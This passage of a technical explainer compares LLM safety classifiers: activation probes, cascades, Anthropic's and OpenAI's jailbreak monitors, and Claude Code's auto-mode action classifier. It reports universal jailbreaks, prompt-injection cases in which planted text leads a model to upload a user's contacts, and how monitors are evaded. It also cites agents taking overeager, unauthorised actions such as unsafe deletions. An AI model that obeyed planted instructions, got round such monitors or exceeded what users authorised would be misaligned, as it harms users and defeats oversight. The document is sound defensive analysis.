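The first term is the share of attacks both checks would miss if their errors were unrelated. The second is the extra share they miss because they tend to fail together. If each check misses 10% of attacks, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. Two independent checks then jointly miss 1% of attacks, and two checks with a correlation of 0.5 miss 5.5%. Two identical checks miss 10%, so the second adds no protection.

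An injection succeeds only if the guard passes it and the main model obeys it, so the main model's own resistance counts as one of the checks. Biswas's figures allow a rough test of whether the guard and the main model fail independently. Prompt Guard 2 missed 56% of about 210 injections, and about 40% of injections worked on the main model. If their failures were unrelated, 22% of attacks should get past both, and Biswas measured 23%. For ProtectAI's detector, the same calculation predicts 27%, and Biswas measured 29%. The errors were therefore close to independent, but the system was still unsafe because the detectors missed so many injections.

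Developers therefore have to weigh a guard's independence against its accuracy. Suppose the main model obeys 10% of injections, and the guard can be either a copy of the main model that misses 10% of attacks or a small detector that misses 60%. The copy's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the main model's failures, while the detector's have none. Then 5.5% of attacks succeed with the copy and 6% with the detector, so the copy protects about as well even though it shares some of the main model's weaknesses. If the correlation were 0.8, 8.2% of attacks would succeed with the copy, and the detector would be the better choice.

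A developer can test which case applies by running the same attacks against the guard and the main model and counting those that defeat both. Differences in design make independence more plausible but don't guarantee it. For example, Anthropic says the two classifiers in auto mode fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. An attack that makes a harmful action look like part of the user's task could still get past both.

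### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has computed so far. An activation probe looks for patterns in these numbers that usually accompany harmful content. It can therefore use the main model's understanding without relying on the model to generate a verdict.

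Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic developed to catch jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token *t*, the software joins the activations from all layers into one list, *ψ_t*. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z_t* = *w* · *ψ_t* + *b*.

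Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant, both learned in training. A score above zero means the probe classifies the exchange as more likely harmful than harmless. The probe scores the answer while the main model is writing it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. Scoring the answer also avoids the problem with probes that check only the end of the prompt, which run too early.

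Scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training Cunningham and colleagues replace each score with the average of the latest 16. Suppose a harmless token scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it each score −2. On its own, the token would look almost certainly harmful, but the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, so it is not flagged. Harmful content usually produces high scores over many tokens, so the average stays high. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

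Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score each token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question. One continues with homework, and the other ends with instructions for a weapon. An ordinary training method would label every token in the first exchange harmless and every token in the second harmful. The shared opening would then have both labels, and the probe would learn to give it about a 50% probability of being harmful. In live use, the probe would assign an elevated probability of harm to every conversation that begins with chemistry.

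Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving some tokens more influence on training than others. If *z̄_t* is the averaged score at token *t*, the weight of that token's error is

exp(*z̄_t*) / Σ exp(*z̄_s*),

where the sum runs over all the scored positions in the exchange. Take a harmful exchange with only four scored positions, three in the opening at −4 and one in the weapon instructions at 3. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, although the label for the exchange is "harmful".

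The same weights also penalize false alarms. If a harmless exchange had those four scores, nearly all the weight would fall on the mistaken 3, and training would lower it sharply. This suits a classifier that can interrupt an answer, because one false alarm is enough to block the rest of a harmless reply.

The probe needs very little computation, because the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a main model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Each activation requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs

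2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token (two per parameter), roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. They compared it with two separate classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of that size. Each had its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku. Leaving out the averaging, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe worse.

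However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A threshold chosen on general chat can therefore be too strict for a service whose users are chemists or biologists. The attacks were also a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the probe. They were all jailbreaks, so the results don't show that such a probe would catch planted instructions. Fomin's results on injections are less encouraging because they varied so much between main models.

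*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes a probe that also depends heavily on the main model. The probe measures how strongly each layer's activations at the prompt's last token point in a direction associated with harm. For harmful prompts, this measure tends to rise steadily from the early layers to the late ones, while for harmless prompts it stays flat or fluctuates. A very small classifier then judges the shape of the curve, including how steadily it rises and at which layer the rise begins. With 32 layers, the measurements take about 262,000 operations per prompt.

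On one main model, OLMo2, the probe's average F1 over eight tests was 89.3%, compared with 87.8% for the best of four guard models. On the other three main models, it averaged between 84.7% and 86.3%, below the best guard. At detecting jailbreaks, the probe beat every guard only on OLMo2, where it scored 98.4% and the best guard 96.9%. It scored between 92.1% and 95.8% on the other main models, although Mohammad and Bayazıt say it beats every guard whichever main model it reads. The paper identifies the guards only as A to D, so a buyer can't tell which products the probe outperformed.

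Probes also require access to the main model's activations, which companies that offer models only as a hosted service generally don't provide. A developer building on Claude can benefit from Anthropic's probes but can't add their own, while a company that runs an open model on its own hardware can. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so each new main model needs a new probe. Training one takes much less compute than training a guard model, but the developer still needs labelled examples and has to test each new probe.

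A probe may make different errors from a classifier that reads text. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked the jailbreak attempts by score, the probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' rankings matched each other, although all three had been trained on the same kind of data. A developer who already has a text classifier may therefore gain more from adding a probe than from adding a second text classifier, and the probe takes little enough compute to check every token.

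## Combining cheap and expensive classifiers

Unlike a probe, a strong separate classifier takes a lot of compute if it checks everything, but it doesn't have to. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute checks every item and sends only the suspicious ones to a second classifier, which uses more compute and makes the decision. A flag from the first classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can flag many more harmless items than users would otherwise tolerate.

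Suppose 100,000 harmless messages and 100 attacks pass through a cascade. The first stage flags 10% of the harmless messages and 98% of the attacks. The second stage would flag 0.1% of the harmless messages, or 100, and 90% of the attacks if it read every message. If the first stage refused everything it flagged, it would refuse 10,000 harmless messages. The cascade refuses at most 100, because the second stage reads only the messages that the first stage flagged.

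The second stage receives 98 of the attacks and, if the two stages' errors are unrelated, catches about 88 of them, compared with the 90 it would have caught alone. This kind of cascade therefore saves money but can't catch more attacks than its second stage would alone. An attack gets through if either stage misses it, so correlated errors do less harm here than between a guard and the main model. If both stages miss the same attacks, the first stage misses nothing that the second would have caught.

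### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs *c*₁ per item, the second stage costs *c*₂, and the first stage escalates a share *p* of the items, the average cost per item is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂.

In a cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first stage costs about a third as much to run as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Halving the first stage's cost would save 38% of the total, compared with 12% for halving the number of escalations.

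The balance changes when the price gap between the two stages is wider. For the million tool results a day in the earlier example, Llama Guard 4 costs $402 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $6,150. If Llama Guard screened everything and escalated 10% to Sonnet, the total would be $402 + $615 = $1,017 a day. Most of that would be spent on Sonnet, so this developer should try to reduce escalations first. A cascade can also cost more than its second stage alone. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, this happens when the first stage escalates more than two-thirds of the traffic.

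Attacks are rare in most traffic, so the share of items escalated is close to the first stage's false positive rate. The saving therefore depends on how well the first stage ranks attacks above harmless items. The small detectors Biswas tested would do this badly for prompt injection. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.63 on planted instructions without harmful wording. If its scores for attacks and for harmless documents followed two bell curves of equal width, it would have to escalate 79% of the harmless documents in order to escalate 90% of those attacks. The general model Biswas used as a judge had an AUC of 0.91, and the same calculation gives 27%. A developer who puts a weak detector first either saves little or lets through attacks that the second stage would have caught.

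### Choosing what to escalate

Cunningham and colleagues escalate everything that scores above a threshold. In another design, the first stage passes items with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and escalates only the rest.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline like this, whose early stages run on an ordinary processor. The developer sets a margin on either side of the threshold, and the pipeline escalates any input whose score falls within it. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, it escalates inputs that score from 0.10 to 0.20. If the margin is 0.15 instead, it escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, and the compute-heavy stage then takes up most of the running time. A margin that works well around a threshold of 0.5 can therefore be far too wide around a low one.

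Sending only inputs with middling scores to the expensive classifier saves money, but it leaves the cheap classifier's confident mistakes unreviewed. This matters for planted instructions, because the larger Prompt Guard model gave the harmlessly worded ones scores near zero, so they would never reach the expensive classifier.

A test in *CT0* (2026) raises the question of whether the second stage of a cascade is worth having. A fast classifier scored 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all written in the style of jailbreaks, in about 8 milliseconds each. The cascade sent requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, about 34% of the total, to a slower classifier that writes out its verdict.

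| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Slow classifier alone, on 510 of the requests | 96.7% | 14.8% |

The cascade came close to the slow classifier's results while running it on only a third of the requests. But the fast classifier did about as well alone when its threshold was set to 0.2. It flagged 34 of the 210 harmless requests and the cascade flagged 31, which is too small a difference to justify a second model. Part of the problem may be that the cascade flagged requests scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 without running the slow classifier on them. Developers should compare a cascade with each of its stages alone, testing the first stage at several thresholds.

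### Anthropic's first system

Anthropic developed its present design in steps and published test results for each. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as scaling up production of restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples for the items on the list, and the developers create more by translating and paraphrasing these examples and adding known jailbreak styles. One classifier reads the prompt. Another reads the answer without the prompt and updates its score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

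Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of this system, but had people attack only the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, it refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use.

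The second version, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, was practical to deploy. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The result from 3,000 hours of human attacks doesn't apply to this version, which uses less compute. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty programme for the first-generation system had found one universal jailbreak.

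An accurate classifier gives no protection if the software doesn't act on its output. One apparent success against the prototype came from a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found bugs that worked as jailbreaks in their later systems, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

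### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a long prompt so that each part looked innocent to the prompt classifier. They could also get the model to answer in disguised terms, for example by giving an innocent word a dangerous meaning in the prompt, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

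Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this general kind. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that damage the answers less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the prompt. It judges the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The prompt shows what any disguised terms mean. A request split into scattered pieces also becomes easier to recognise once the model starts to answer, because the model often has to put the pieces together.

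The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues used the same type of classifier they had used for prompts, built on Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it whole exchanges to read. This increased the compute for screening by 50% because Haiku, rather than a smaller model, now had to read the answers.

### Four systems compared

To reduce that cost, Cunningham and colleagues built the two-stage cascade described above, with a smaller exchange classifier in front of one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. In their last system, an activation probe replaced the smaller classifier in the first stage.

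They measured robustness by paying people to try to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table gives compute relative to the oldest design. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's counts, since the paper doesn't report them.

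| | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10–32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1–32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3–21) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

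The savings in compute are large, but the cascade accounts for only part of the first, a 5.4-fold drop between the second system and the third. Updating the second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. That is somewhat less than the factor of 2.3 (1/0.43) that the compute formula predicts.

The next reduction in compute fits the formula well. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, so the total is about 5.5% of the compute needed to run Haiku on everything. The two-stage cascade used 43%, nearly eight times as much. Anthropic estimates that the last system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.

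How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as 87% lower than the 2025 system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old design, it refused 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. The probe system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. All these rates are low (0.05% is one query in 2,000), and some of the refused queries were presumably harmful. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without affecting users.

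### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

In the last system, the probe still has a say after it escalates an exchange. The software combines its score with that of the Haiku classifier:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

Suppose the system blocks any exchange whose combined score is above zero. If the probe gives an exchange 3 and the classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, and the system blocks an answer that the classifier alone would have passed. If the probe gives it only 1, the combined score is −0.35 and the answer continues. An attacker who fools the classifier still has to keep the probe's score down. Combining classifiers' scores this way is called ensembling.

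Averaging two scores helps more when their errors differ. If each score has a random error of the same variance, and the two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the error of the plain average has a variance of

(1 + *ρ*)/2

times the original. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.4, it removes 30%. The probe's scores agree less with Haiku's than the smaller text classifier's do, so the probe should be the better partner.

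The test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges supports this. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while pairing the two text classifiers helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the result.

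Ensembling the two stages also lets a cascade outperform its second stage, which is impossible if the second stage alone makes the decision. On the recorded exchanges, the probe and Haiku together did better than Haiku alone while using a hundredth of the compute. The reduction in compute is smaller on live traffic, about 18-fold, because the probe escalated 5.5% of it.

The ensemble can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't escalate, because the attack never reaches Haiku. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The recorded attacks can't confirm or refute this, because nobody had adapted them to the probe. The human testing is more relevant, but it produced very few successful attacks.

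### How much the human tests can establish

The intervals in the table assume that vulnerabilities are rare, independent events. A count of one is compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6, and dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 0.1 to 28 per million. All four intervals overlap. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, chance would still produce a split of 13 to 1, or one more favourable to the newer system, about 15% of the time, given the number of queries each received. The order of the three newer systems is even more uncertain.

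The evidence for reading the whole exchange is better. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the old design. If the designs were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large in favour of the three systems would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time.

But the tests also differed in ways that these calculations don't include. The main model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first test, Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. The higher reward and the samples should have helped attackers. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against a credit allowance, which may have encouraged people to send more careless queries and so lowered the number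 of vulnerabilities per query.

The time attackers needed doesn't show steady progress either. Participants estimated that four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Finding the single high-risk vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours, although it didn't yield answers to all eight questions.

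Anthropic ran and scored these tests itself. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In the abstract of the conference version, they present the cascade as the production system and report that no attack obtained answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's, but they don't mention the experts' jailbreaks. Participants in the newest system's bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak, but that system received about a third as many queries as the cascade did, so this isn't strong evidence that it would withstand the same experts.

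### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first checks for a subject rather than an attack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether any part of a conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If so, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides which threat category, if any, the answer falls into, and blocks high-risk answers.

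A subject is usually easier to recognise than an attack, because the classifier doesn't have to work out what the user intends. But the classifier also escalates every harmless question on the subject. These may be a small share of the traffic on a general chat service, but a service for biologists could escalate nearly everything, and the cascade would then cost more than running the reasoning model alone. The design doesn't work for prompt injection, because a planted instruction can be about anything.

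For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added first-tier classifiers that read the main model's activations. A flag from any first-tier classifier is enough to escalate. Unlike Anthropic's weighted sum, this rule doesn't let a low score offset a high one, so it should catch more attacks at the first tier but also raise more false alarms. The extra false alarms are tolerable because they only lead to further review. In some higher-risk uses, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful, then blocks or resumes it. OpenAI also trains the main model's refusals on biological topics separately from the classifiers, to make their errors less correlated.

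OpenAI reports how many of its test cases the full system for GPT-5.6 caught.

| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that the system flagged either the prompt or the answer, checking both helped in biology but added less than one point in cybersecurity, where the two checks must have missed mostly the same cases. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show miss rates for ordinary traffic. They are also hard to compare with other systems' figures because OpenAI doesn't give false positive rates with them.

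OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. The best one hardly reduced the model's ability. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Attackers therefore don't always have to accept worse answers, as Cunningham and colleagues had feared. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That last result applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had already found and fixed.

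### Results from outside testers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and that they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The testers could see the second-tier monitor's reasoning and exact policy, as well as the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Real attackers don't have this access and would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before release, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

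OpenAI told four private companies which stage had blocked their attempts to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which include how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how far it weakens the model.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured both kinds of error. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra turned away nearly five times as many harmless requests, so part of its improvement on harmful ones may come from stricter settings. The figures also include refusals by the main model, so they don't measure the classifiers alone.

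UK AISI and its US counterpart also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and Anthropic says their findings helped strengthen the system. UK AISI has since reported universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, although the result may not apply to Anthropic's probe-based system.

OpenAI doesn't expect its monitors to stop every harmful answer. It reasons that a serious biological or cyber attack takes many steps, so a user who has to evade the monitor again at each step will fail repeatedly and may lose the account. If the monitor has 80.6% recall and its errors are independent, fewer than 1% of attempts would get three harmful requests in a row past it (0.194³). This reasoning doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, which works at every step, so both companies concentrate on finding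 such jailbreaks. The reasoning also applies poorly to prompt injection, where a single missed instruction may be enough to send a user's contacts to a stranger.

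## Deciding what the classifier reads and what happens when it flags

An attacker can mislead a classifier only through the text it reads, so developers can reduce evasion by choosing that text carefully, without making the classifier larger. The auto mode of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, takes this approach, and Anthropic has documented its design in unusual detail.

Claude Code originally required the user's approval before running commands or changing files on their computer. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people stop paying attention when they see many of them. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, uses classifiers to make these decisions instead.

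Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two classifiers. A prompt injection probe scans tool results, such as web pages, files and command output, before the main model reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the main model, the software adds a warning to the result before passing it on. A separate action classifier judges what the main model proposes to do. This classifier is a general model with a long screening prompt. It was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. It reads the user's messages and the main model's tool calls, including proposed commands, but not the tool results or the main model's prose, which the software removes.

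File reads and searches skip the action classifier because they can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder skip it because users can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier unless they match a narrow type of command the user has already approved.

### One planted instruction, step by step

Suppose Claude Code is asked to summarise the walking-route page from the earlier example, which contains a planted instruction to send the user's contacts elsewhere. The probe reads the page first. If it detects the planted instruction, the main model receives the page with a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for.

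The main model then reads the page. If it follows the planted instructions anyway, it proposes a command that uploads the contacts. The action classifier reads the request for a summary and the upload command, but not the page, so the planted instructions can't make it classify the upload as part of the task.

The action classifier is a cascade that uses the same model twice. In the first stage, the model outputs a single token and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding. The second stage adds little computation because the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

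If the second stage also blocks the upload, the software gives the main model the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and asks the user what to do. If Claude Code is running unattended, the software ends the session instead.

### What hiding the tool results costs

The action classifier doesn't see the results of the main model's lookups, so it can't tell where a detail in a proposed action came from. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the main model proposes to cancel job abc123 on a shared cluster. The model may have found that ID by looking up the user's jobs, or it may have made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to injection. Anthropic's rules treat anything the main model chose for itself as unauthorised, so the classifier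 may block the cancellation even when the ID is right.

When Anthropic restored the tool results and the main model's prose to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the main model exceeds what the user authorised without being attacked. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the model's own account less influence over the verdict. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

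These tests are weak evidence that hiding tool results protects against injection. Anthropic reported no figures, restored both kinds of text together, and measured the effect on actions that involved no attacker. The main reason to expect protection is that text can't directly influence a classifier that never reads it. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how many attacks the design stops.

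Other people's text can still reach the action classifier through CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that often comes with a project. Anthropic's documentation says the classifier reads this file but ignores auto mode rules in a project's settings files, because whoever wrote a downloaded project could otherwise grant it exceptions. CLAUDE.md carries a similar risk, so users should read it before they work on a stranger's project in auto mode.

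Delegation can also get unauthorised actions past the classifier. When a second agent takes on part of a task, the main model's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so the second agent's work looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main model delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's request. The classifier runs again when the second agent finishes, in case something that agent read has redirected it.

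### How many dangerous actions get through

Anthropic tested the action classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on generated attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data theft missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

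The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms. It also releases 39 of the data-theft attempts that the first stage had stopped, so misses rise from 18 to 57.

The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (95% Wilson interval). The interval for the data-theft attempts is narrower, 4.4% to 7.3%, but a model generated those attempts, and real attackers may write different ones. Neither figure is a miss rate for prompt injection, though data theft is closer to what an injection would try to achieve.

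In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the assistant to "clean up the PR" hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. This suggests injections will be hardest to catch when the harmful action resembles the user's task.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests, many deliberately vague, for jobs such as deleting old files or restarting services. There was no attacker, but the main model attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let through 115 of them (81%). Of those, 51 were edits to project files, which the action classifier never reviews. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%).

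Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they made their test deliberately hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The unreviewed edits matter more for untrusted content. If an injection can achieve its aim by changing a project file, only the probe and the main model's own resistance can stop it.

Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against injections in July 2026, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But even without auto mode, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts on the three models. The test therefore provides almost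 no evidence of how often the classifiers would stop an attack that would otherwise succeed.

The attacks also weren't adapted to auto mode, because the testers had optimised them against an older model, Opus 4.7. With 72 scenarios, a system that was vulnerable in 4% of such scenarios would have about a 5% chance of passing every one (0.96⁷²).

In the same test, OpenAI's equivalent, an automatic reviewer, had a higher attack success rate to reduce. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer, a drop of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

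The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger later succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of attempts, in samples of five. The samples are too small to establish a rate, but they show that the result of zero in 720 doesn't hold for every attack. Rehberger says Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

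### When a classifier should read more

Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers improved when they read the prompt together with the answer, but its action classifier worked better when it read less. Which approach works better depends on whether the classifier can reach a verdict without the attacker's text.

An exchange classifier has to read the attacker's prompt to interpret a disguised answer, even though the prompt may mislead it. In an injection, the attacker's text explains why the main model attempts an action, but the classifier only has to decide whether the user authorised that action, which it can usually do from the user's request and the command. The probe, however, must read the untrusted content because it has to find the planted instruction itself.

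Extra information can also help an action classifier if it comes from a source the attacker doesn't control. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software now shows the classifier which changes would be lost. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic never saw.

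A classifier that reads only a command can't tell what the command will do if that depends on other files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to clean up and rebuild a program. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project, so it deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container without network access. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. A classifier then reads a short report of these effects. If the classifier approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the main model the reason.

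Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task was paired with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows how the results changed depending on what the classifier read.

| The classifier reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
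| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading the full dialogue made the classifier stricter, but it still couldn't tell a dangerous tool from its harmless twin. It could distinguish them when given the observed effects. Giving it predicted effects instead reduced harm about as much, but the classifier remained uncertain and kept blocking the harmless twins.

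Reading the command with its observed effects gave the best result in this test, where the user never wanted the damage. In ordinary work, a user may well ask the assistant to delete files, and a classifier that doesn't read the request can't distinguish deletions the user asked for from unwanted ones. Anthropic's version that read only tool calls had this problem.

The classifier's ability still matters. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the classifier, observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

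They also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier, and harm on these tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both systems used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so 62.7% isn't the rate for the auto mode Anthropic ships. Nobody had adapted the attacks to Caper. A program might behave differently when it detects the container, and planted text might reach the classifier through the report. The container adds about half a second to each approved command.

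### What each response costs when the flag is wrong

The cost of a false positive depends on what the system does with a flag, and so does the protection from a correct one.

| Response | Cost of a false positive | Weakness when the flag is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Block and stop | The user loses the rest of the task | None for that item |
| Warn the main model | A few extra tokens and some needless suspicion | The main model may obey the attack anyway |
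| Strip the flagged passage | The answer may be incomplete without anyone noticing | The classifier may leave part of the attack in place |
| Ask a person | An interruption, and less attention to the next request | The person may approve the action |
| Block and let the main model retry | One more attempt, usually by another route | A redirected model gets further chances |

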